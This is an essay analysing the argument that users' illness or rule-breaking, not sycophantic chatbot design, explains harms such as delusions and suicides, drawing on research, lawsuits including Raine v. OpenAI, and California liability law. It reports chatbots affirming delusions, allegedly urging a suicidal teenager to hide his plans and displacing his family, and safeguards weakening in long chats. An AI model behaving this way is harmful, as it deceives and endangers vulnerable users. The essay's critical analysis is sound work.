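# Blaming the User for Harm from AI Assistants That Validate

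## The argument that the user is the cause

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for work, advice and company, and many of these systems tend to agree with whoever is typing. Since 2025, journalists, doctors and families have described users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation, or who harmed themselves after an assistant went along with their thinking. Some of the families have sued. Companies and commentators often respond with the user-responsibility argument, which attributes the harm to the user's illness, rule-breaking or circumstances and not to the product's design.

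Suppose a man who has barely slept for a week tells an AI assistant that the number plates on his street have started to spell out a message for him. The assistant replies that he has noticed something most people would miss, and that so many matches can hardly be chance. He sends more plates, the assistant finds more meaning in them each time, and ten days later he is in a psychiatric ward.

The company argues that the man was already falling ill and would have found his message in song lyrics or the evening news if he had never opened the app. His family argues that the company built a model that agrees with its users, including this man, who needed somebody to tell him he was wrong. Both accounts can be true of the same man. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) describes real events of 2025 much as the family would, reporting that a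 company adjusted its product and unintentionally destabilised some of the people using it.

### What the terms mean

An assistant validates a user when it affirms their beliefs, feelings or plans, whether or not these are true or safe. The reply about the number plates does this, and so does a reply telling a widow that her anger makes sense. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) describes five levels of validation, from criticising the user's view to glorifying it. About a thousand people read replies at each level to stories of conflict at work or in private life. Their trust in the assistant was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became heavy. Ratings of warmth mostly fell there too, but in stories about a strained personal relationship they rose again at the most effusive level. The participants were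 reading about other people's conflicts, and someone in the middle of their own may find flattery harder to spot.

Unlike politeness, sycophancy is a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy or users' interests to tell them what they want to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a reply sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, or a view of themselves), the reply moves toward that cue, and doing so makes it less truthful, for example by leaving out a correction. In one example, a student complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks whether a paper's introduction is ready for a top conference. It is acceptable for the reply to praise the introduction's strengths and suggest checking it against reviewers' likely concerns, but sycophantic to call the advisor too cautious and advise against much revision.

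The same rule separates harmful validation from ordinary empathy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously but rejects the belief, stating that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." The reply about the number plates affirmed both the feeling and the belief. According to *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), relatives who read real delusional conversations found that the user had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that the assistant agreed.

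In practice the line is hard to draw. When three annotators applied the rule of Li and colleagues to 48 items, their agreement on whether truthfulness had suffered was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which draws on ratings from 877 people, reports a consistent link between how sycophantic a model seems and how empathic it seems, so a developer who trains for warmth may get sycophancy as well.

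A model disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, produced by training and settings and found across many users. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that raters prefer answers that match what they already believe. Researchers can detect a disposition by keeping the user's words the same and changing the model. Yu and Rau gave ten models the same twenty real conflicts and found clear differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated least, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 validated most. The same ten models scored all the replies, including their own. In an earlier part of the study, models' ratings had not exactly matched people's, so the ranking deserves more trust than the scores.

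User vulnerability is a trait or circumstance, such as youth, mental illness or isolation, that makes a user more likely to be harmed. It need not be a diagnosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of a 26-year-old woman who became psychotic while using a chatbot and had no history of psychosis or mania. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which lists reported cases with separate columns for the user's prior vulnerability and the AI's role, adds that she had gone 36 hours short of sleep and had resumed taking a stimulant. Her case can therefore be used to blame the chatbot, given her lack of prior psychosis or mania, or to clear it, given the sleep loss and the stimulant.

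### Five forms of the argument

People who blame the user make one or more of these claims:

- The user was already unwell.
- The user broke the rules.
- The user had a warning and chose to go on.
- The product harms only a small minority.
- Something else in the user's life did it.

They need different proof, and evidence for one often does nothing for another.

An opinion piece, The American Spectator's *A New Psychosis Consuming America*, states the "already unwell" claim this way: "The props change. The illness does not." The claim succeeds only if the same harm would have come about as soon and as badly without the assistant's agreement, which an existing illness alone doesn't show. John Torous, a psychiatrist interviewed in Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), describes a patient for whom that is likely. Someone developing schizophrenia comes to believe that a chatbot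 has supernatural powers, and taking the chatbot away would probably not change the course of the illness. He also describes a patient for whom it is unlikely, a person who manages a diagnosed illness well but then begins a fake romance with a chatbot, stays up all night with it, and starts to sleep less and withdraw from other people.

Torous thinks that AI very rarely triggers psychosis in someone who was not otherwise likely to develop it, which supports the companies' argument. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist, has described a dozen patients whose psychotic episodes chatbots had worsened. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he accepts that people "come in with vulnerabilities" but rejects the companies' conclusion that the user is the cause, because he thinks AI speeds up and intensifies what follows. Nobody can yet say how often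 chatbots trigger psychosis or how often they worsen it. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that journalists hear about the dramatic cases, and that no one has counted the heavy users who come to no harm.

OpenAI has made the rule-breaking claim in the Raine case, a suit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The claim holds only if the user knew the rule, following it would have prevented the harm, and the company could not reasonably have planned for the breach. The last condition is hard to meet where companies already plan for breaches. Anthropic, for example, requires users of Claude to be adults, but it also runs software that flags users who reveal that they are younger. Following the rules may not be enough to protect users either. OpenAI concedes in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows long, and a user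 can have a long conversation without breaking any rule.

The claim about warnings holds only if the warning named the danger that came about, reached the user while they could still act on it, and was of a kind that works when people heed it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested the last condition by simulating a perfectly rational user who talks with a chatbot that sometimes picks its replies to please. In a delusional spiral, user and chatbot reinforce each other over a long exchange, and the user grows more confident in a false belief. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, but at moderate rates of sycophancy they still spiralled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. A simulation cannot settle how real people respond to a warning, but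 this one shows that a user could take a warning seriously, reason without error and still end up deluded.

The claim about a small minority rests on figures like OpenAI's. The company estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues apply those shares to 800 million weekly users and get roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Both numbers include people who would have been in trouble anyway, some of whom the assistant may have helped, so neither is a count of people the product harmed.

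A low rate of harm also doesn't show who caused the harm that did occur. It can support a serious argument against protecting the few, but only if doing so would harm everyone else more than it would help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who valued ChatGPT's validation as support in hard times and as a place to think aloud without judgment. An assistant that treated every odd remark as a symptom would fail them.

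The last claim is that something else caused the harm, such as a bereavement, a drug, a lost job or loneliness. Anyone who makes it has to show that the other cause was enough by itself and did not work through the assistant. This is hard to show for sleeplessness. Torous notes that people in these cases often stay up all night and isolate themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. If the user was awake because of the chatbot, the lost sleep is part of how the product did its damage, so it can't be a rival explanation.

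### Where people make the argument

Claims about small minorities and adult choice carry most weight when a company is deciding what its product should do next for all its users. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults, he presented it as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Commercial interests also affect such decisions. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, recounts that some people at OpenAI objected to excessively validating language before the April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model, but the company overruled them after tests showed that users kept coming back.

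A court decides who is liable for harm already done to one person, and that person's illness can support either side. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a 2026 suit by a man with bipolar disorder. He alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that, because it lacked safeguards, it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to harm himself. A defendant might argue that the disorder explains the harm, while the plaintiff argues that it is why the product should have behaved differently.

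People who discuss AI safety and policy disagree about what these episodes reveal about the technology. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, dismissed "AI psychosis" as a moral panic like the earlier one over social media, according to Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder's 'AI Psychosis'*. Sacks accepted that the United States has a mental health crisis but denied that AI was to blame. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers the objection that the users "were about to break anyway" with the example of a man called John, who agrees that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is dangerous but regularly does it. John's conduct is bad however fragile his friends were, and it is a reason not to give him power.

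The analogy works for judging the model's disposition. It cannot show that John caused any particular breakdown, which a court would have to consider. Conversely, proof that one plaintiff would have fallen ill regardless could defeat the claim and still give a product team very little information about its other users.

### When an explanation becomes an excuse

A cause of a harm is something that made a difference to whether it happened, and most harms have several. Showing that the man with the number plates was exhausted and falling ill establishes one cause, but it does not stop the assistant's replies from being another.

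Whether the replies were a cause depends on what would have happened if the same man had sent the same message and received a different answer. The assistant could have said that he sounded frightened, that the plates carried no message, that a week without sleep can make anyone see patterns, and that he should ring a doctor that day. If he would still have reached the ward on the same day in the same state, the company's explanation is sound and the design made no difference to him. If he would have rung the doctor and slept, the design explains why the harm happened at all, though his illness still explains why it happened to him and not to his neighbour.

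The Spectator piece compares ChatGPT with cult documents and political pamphlets, and asks whether a sick person would have found some other prop. That is the wrong comparison for judging a design, because a designer chooses between one assistant and a better one, and an assistant, unlike a pamphlet, can be redesigned to disagree with the user. "The user was ill" becomes an excuse when someone uses it to avoid asking whether a different design would have prevented the harm.

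OpenAI tested an earlier and an updated version of GPT-5 on the same set of more than a thousand difficult mental health conversations. Automated graders scored the earlier version as meeting OpenAI's standards 27 per cent of the time and the updated version 92 per cent. Since the model had changed and the conversations had not, it is difficult to blame the earlier replies on the users. The figures do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the conversations to be hard, and they measure replies rather than injuries.

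Critics of the companies can also skip the question of whether a plainer reply would have kept the user well. Torous complains that people now apply the label "AI psychosis" to any episode in which AI played a part, which obscures the cases where the chatbot may have been the trigger. A transcript full of flattery proves that the model flattered the user, but not that the flattery caused the harm, and some users would have become ill even with plainer replies.

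Altman has cited users' vulnerability both to set a requirement for ChatGPT's design and to answer criticism of it. In August 2025, he said that if a user is fragile and prone to delusion, "we do not want the AI to reinforce that", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT*. Futurism's *Going on the Record* reports a later exchange with his rival Elon Musk. Musk, reacting to a post that linked ChatGPT to at least nine deaths, warned people to keep their loved ones away from it, and Altman replied that some of its users "may be in very fragile mental states".

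## How AI companies have used the argument

OpenAI set out its fullest version of the user-responsibility argument in a court filing on 25 November 2025. The filing answered a suit by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam had died by suicide that April at 16. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, and most of the reasons it gave concern Adam himself. Lawyers tend to include every defence they may want later in an answer, because a defendant who leaves one out can lose the right to raise it, so some of OpenAI's defences may never reach a jury.

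### What the Raines allege

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish. His family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that it became his closest confidant within months, and that it worked "exactly as designed" when it validated "his most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". Adam once wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out what he was planning and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the plan from his family.

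The parents claim that ChatGPT had a design defect, which in law is a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, and that OpenAI failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. Much of their design claim rests on changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models. They allege that ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it came out in 2022. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to let users who raised the subject "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations" instead. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the family's case, though Adam might also have written more because his condition was getting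 worse for other reasons.

### OpenAI's answer, plea by plea

OpenAI argued that a full reading of Adam's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* reports that the company relied on what Adam had told the chatbot. He had described recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back years before he first used it, and had written that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. These messages are relatively good evidence for the "already unwell" and "something else" claims because Adam wrote them himself. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selected portions of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

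The parents can accept all of this and still have a case, because their son's history predates his use of ChatGPT and their allegations concern the months after he started using it. They also allege that ChatGPT worked to displace his family and friends. If they prove it, ChatGPT contributed to the isolation that OpenAI offers as another cause.

OpenAI's best evidence about the product itself is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services or to people he trusted more than 100 times. That many referrals make it hard to argue that ChatGPT only ever encouraged him. But the count covers one kind of reply in thousands of chats and leaves out what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals. In the blog post where OpenAI conceded that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, published the day the Raines sued, it gave the example of a chatbot that correctly names a suicide hotline at first and, many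 messages later, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI also deliberately trained ChatGPT to keep talking to users who discuss suicide and direct them to helplines, according to a member of its safety team. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the employee told the New York Times before the suit that users find being cut off jarring. There is a serious case for this policy, since a refusal can leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous exchanges or passed them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

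OpenAI also pleaded that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules the company accuses him of breaking: users under 18 need a parent's permission, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or bypass its safety measures.

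Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". If OpenAI had told the model to stay in conversations about suicide, it had foreseen that users would start them. The referrals are further evidence of this, because a company builds them only if it expects users in crisis. Edelson's reply is weaker against the rule on safety measures, because a user who deliberately gets round a safeguard is doing something its makers tried to prevent. The transcripts will have to show how far Adam did so.

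Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, an automated news summary, adds comparative fault and Section 230 to the list of defences. Under comparative fault, the injured person's share of the blame reduces the damages and, in some places, can bar them. This defence is a fallback because it matters only if the product was also at fault. The parents can respond with Edelson's point about programming and the fact that Adam was 16.

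The company also cited a limitation of liability in its terms, under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". The clause applies most naturally to a user who acted on a wrong fact. The Raines' central complaint is that ChatGPT agreed with their son's despair, and he could not have checked that agreement against another source.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Someone libeled in a website's comments can therefore usually sue the commenter but not the website. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop. Adam wrote his own messages, but ChatGPT generated the replies. To win on this plea, OpenAI would have to persuade the court that the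 replies count as somebody else's information, perhaps because they drew on Adam's prompts or on the model's training text. The Raines are suing over how OpenAI designed the product and what it failed to warn about, and they can argue that neither involves publishing. Like the pleas about Adam, this one places the source of the harm outside the company, but a court could accept it without ruling on his illness or conduct.

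### When the victim was somebody else

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. Two suits followed, one on behalf of each estate.

OpenAI can argue against the claim for Soelberg's estate much as it did in Adam Raine's case. Most of those arguments do not apply to the claim for the estate of his mother, Adams. She never used the product, so she broke no terms and ignored no warning, and no illness of hers explains her death. OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg's illness, or his own act, caused her death. That would blame the user for harm to a third person, who could not have avoided it by logging off.

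The federal court has so far ruled only on procedure, not on what caused either death. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to throw out the suit for Soelberg's estate, rejecting OpenAI's argument that it should not go ahead alongside the other suit, in a California state court.

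Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and denied any duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the shooting, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She also rejects OpenAI's appeal to the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

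In the Raine case, OpenAI cites ChatGPT's many responses to Adam's distress in its defence, which assumes that ChatGPT could recognise danger in a conversation. In the Florida case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known of the danger. Both positions can be true if a boy's open talk of suicide is easier to recognise than a gunman's preparations, but that depends on what the gunman typed.

### The Character.AI case

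Character.AI makes chatbots that play characters and companions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, the defendants argued that the chatbot is a service and that the First Amendment protects its ideas and expressions as speech. That argument does not depend on the user's age or health, so the defence did not need to blame Sewell.

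In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and she declined at that early stage to hold that its output was speech. Tech Justice Law, which worked on the case for Garcia, stresses that the judge also kept the two founders as defendants. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. No jury heard the evidence, and the settlement does not establish whether the design caused Sewell's death.

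### Adults with and without an earlier illness

The "already unwell" claim depends on the user's history, which differs among the adults who are suing. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports on a man with bipolar disorder, an illness OpenAI can point to. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no earlier mental illness. To make the claim about him, OpenAI would have to argue that he had an undiagnosed predisposition, which is equally hard to prove or rule out.

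Lawyers for a group of plaintiffs have tried to shift attention from the users to the product. In a memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they point out that all eight users in their first group of cases, aged 16 to 48, were using GPT-4o, and that the alleged harm arose in or after April 2025. If one version of a product harmed such different people, its disposition is a plausible cause. But lawyers choose which cases to bring, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for much of that time, so users who fell ill for other reasons would mostly have been using it too.

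In some cases, nobody accuses the model of agreeing with the user. Axios mentions a 29-year-old woman whose mother wrote about her death in the New York Times. ChatGPT did not encourage the woman to kill herself, but it also did not report that she was in danger, as the law would have required a human therapist to do. Any failure by the product was a missing safeguard rather than validation.

### The coordinated cases in California

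On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Murphy put the cases on hold until a new judge took charge. His order covers how the courts will manage the suits, not whether ChatGPT was defective or whether any user was to blame.

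By 1 December 2026, the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

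Charbel Habib, an engineer from Lebanon and one of the newer plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, offered him dark ideas unprompted, and did not end the conversation when he brought up suicide. Mathias died in April 2026, almost eight months after OpenAI publicly described how its safeguards can weaken. His father told reporters, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." This is a failure-to-warn claim, and it contradicts any suggestion that Mathias understood the danger and went ahead.

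### Why state suits leave less room to blame a user

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, much like the charge in the states' recently settled claims against Meta. Texas sued on 23 October, and Oregon has also sued.

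In a deception case, the court decides whether a company misled the public. A state seeking penalties for a false safety claim does not have to prove why one boy died, so his illness, family life and breach of the terms are largely irrelevant. There is also no single injured user whose share of blame could reduce the award.

Some of OpenAI's defenses in the Raine case may help the states. It cites the rule that minors need a parent's permission, but the states challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. It also cites users' promise not to rely on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth, which invites questions about how it encouraged people to trust the product. The eight states accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Texas similarly alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's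 *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026).

The eight states also treat sycophancy as part of the deception. They allege that OpenAI manipulated users with agreeable replies and imitated emotion to raise engagement and build dependency. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want court orders to change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. Such an order would address the model's behaviour toward all users, regardless of any individual user's problems.

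OpenAI can still argue that its safety statements fairly described a product that is safe for nearly everyone, which is the small-minority claim again, or that its terms told people about the risks. Where a state seeks damages, or sues for negligence as Florida does, causation matters again, and the condition of particular users may too. The company can also question the states' motives. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Elon Musk, a competitor of OpenAI, is backing the Texas attorney general's Senate campaign. Politics may help explain the timing of a suit, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's safety claims were true.

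OpenAI responded publicly to the eight states' lawsuit without blaming users. In its statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, conceded that "no system can be perfect", and asked for rules that cover the whole industry.

### What OpenAI tells the public

OpenAI's executives also cite users' vulnerability to explain product decisions. In the October 2025 post on X that announced erotica for verified adults, Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. He used the claim that only a small minority of users are vulnerable to justify a design change, not to blame anyone for a death.

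In its posts about safety, by contrast, OpenAI often attributes failures to the model. In August 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen short in recognising "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Psychiatric Times (2025) reports that it promised better tools to detect distress and suggested changes such as reducing sycophancy. Later that month it published the post on long conversations, which Edwards (2025) discusses alongside the Raine lawsuit. The company wrote that it was responding to "recent heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in the midst of acute crises". According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), it planned to let parents see how their teenagers use ChatGPT and was exploring emergency contacts, but it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

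OpenAI did not concede in any of these posts that ChatGPT caused a death, and a company should be free to improve a product without admitting that the old version killed someone. But the posts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plea that Adam's use was unforeseeable. In August it told the public that people in acute crisis were using ChatGPT and that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. Three months later it suggested to a court that nobody could have foreseen how one such person used the product. OpenAI can reply that the posts came after Adam's death and show only what it had learned by August. To prove what it knew while he was alive, the Raines will need the company's internal records from before April.

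## How liability law treats vulnerable and rule-breaking users

A person who sues over an injury generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that its conduct or product fell short, and that this failure caused the injury. The defendant can then raise defences, and if those fail, the jury sets the damages. A user's illness or rule-breaking can matter a great deal at one stage and hardly at all at the next. A history of depression, for instance, helps a company argue that the harm would have happened without its chatbot, but it is no reason to reduce the damages for harm the chatbot did cause.

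The coordinated suits against OpenAI are in California, whose courts developed the main rules in cases about cars, construction machinery and a church. Applying those rules to a chatbot requires some argument by analogy, and several of them differ in other states.

### What a company owes a user in danger

A California statute makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, this responsibility does not extend to injuries that people bring on themselves, wilfully or through carelessness, so the statute already contains a version of the user-responsibility argument.

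The law distinguishes a duty to take care not to injure someone from a duty to prevent their suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who had killed himself argued that his pastors, who knew he was suicidal, should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court disagreed. It had found a duty to prevent suicide only where there was a special relationship, such as a hospital's with a patient in its care, and it held that foreseeing the danger does not create such a relationship. It also worried that a wider duty would discourage counselling and that people would avoid seeking help for fear of being committed.

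OpenAI can use much of the reasoning in *Nally*. It has no custody of its users and knows only what they type, and its decision not to report self-harm cases to the police reflects a similar concern about privacy. But the court stressed that it was protecting voluntary, "noncommercial and noncustodial" help, and ChatGPT is a commercial product. The court also rejected a duty to intervene, whereas a family that accuses a chatbot of encouraging their son is complaining about something the product did, which the ordinary duty of care can cover. *Nally* is a greater obstacle in cases like that of the 29-year-old woman whom ChatGPT neither encouraged nor reported as being in danger.

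Product liability avoids part of this problem, because a manufacturer is liable for putting a defective product on the market and the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. OpenAI therefore has a lot to gain from arguing that ChatGPT is a service. If that argument succeeded, the families would have to rely more on negligence claims, where OpenAI could dispute that it owed a duty of care.

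### When a design is defective

Ray Barker had little training and was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader when the machine seemed to tip on sloping ground. He jumped off, and a piece of falling timber hit him. The defendants blamed his inexperience and said he had misused the loader by taking it onto steep terrain. A jury sided with them, but the California Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), partly because the trial judge had told jurors to consider only the loader's "intended use" rather than any use the maker could reasonably foresee.

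The court also set out two tests for a design defect, and a product that fails either one is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors can weigh how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what consumers would lose with it. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers, because the maker has most of the technical evidence.

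The California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test to failures that people can judge from everyday experience. Terri Soule's ankles broke when another car struck her Camaro and a front wheel collapsed towards her feet. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have used only the risk-benefit test.

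The families suing OpenAI have good reason to prefer the consumer-expectation test, because a company can't answer it with expert evidence about the trade-offs in its design. They can argue that anyone knows a homework helper should not encourage a child's suicidal thoughts. *Soule* describes an earlier appeal, *West v. Johnson & Johnson*, in which a woman developed toxic shock syndrome from tampons before the danger was widely known. The appeal court allowed the test because she had every right to expect that such an ordinary product would not make her seriously ill. The case also helps the families answer the small-minority claim, since the illness was rare.

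OpenAI can reply that whether to keep talking to a suicidal user is a hard clinical question, and that most people have no settled view of how software should handle it. A recent ruling makes it risky for families to rely on the consumer expectations test alone. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her new Tesla, and her two-year-old son climbed in, started the car and hit her with it. She relied only on that test, and the California Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the trial judge's decision to end her case, because she had not shown that the test applied.

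The claim that only a small minority of users are at risk carries weight under the risk-benefit test, because an unlikely danger counts for less, but the test also considers how severe the harm is, and here it may be a death. Another factor is whether a safer design was possible. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that jurors in a strict liability case may hear about improvements a maker introduced after the injury, which they usually can't in a negligence case. OpenAI's tests of its updated GPT-5 could therefore become evidence against the company, though they would not settle whether it could have made GPT-4o equally safe months earlier.

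### Whether the design made a difference

California uses the substantial-factor test of causation, under which the defendant's conduct or product must contribute materially to the harm but need not be its only cause. A user's bereavement or job loss therefore does not rule out causation if the chatbot also contributed materially to the harm.

General Motors argued that the collision would have broken Soule's ankles however the car was designed. The California Supreme Court agreed that a defect can't be a substantial factor if the same injuries would have happened without it, and said the trial judge should have told the jury so explicitly. The "already unwell" claim is the same argument, and a company that can prove it should win. General Motors had evidence for its theory, but the jury awarded Soule $1.65 million, and the court upheld the award because it found the errors in the jury instructions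 harmless.

Soule did not have to show that her car caused the crash. Carmakers know that crashes happen, so they are liable for the additional injuries that a sound design would have prevented, whoever caused the collision. A chatbot company could likewise be liable for additional harm to a user who was already falling ill. Suppose the man with the number plates spent four weeks in hospital after the flattering replies, but would have spent one week there after plain replies. His claim would be for the other three weeks.

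Measuring that difference is much harder for an illness than for a car crash. Both sides in *Soule* relied on crash tests, but no psychiatrist can rerun a man's illness with different replies from the assistant. Experts would have to infer its likely course from his history, the timing of his symptoms and what happened to similar patients. They may well disagree.

### When suicide breaks the causal chain

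Courts long treated suicide as a new and independent cause that relieved everyone else of liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal replaced that rule with one that depends on the defendant's intentions and the dead person's state of mind. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and humiliated him until he became disturbed and took his own life.

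The court held that the defendants were liable for his death if they meant to cause him serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in his death. They could be liable even if he knew what he was doing and no one could have foreseen his death. This rule will rarely help families suing a chatbot company, because they would have to prove that the company intended serious distress or suffering, and its staff probably never read the conversation.

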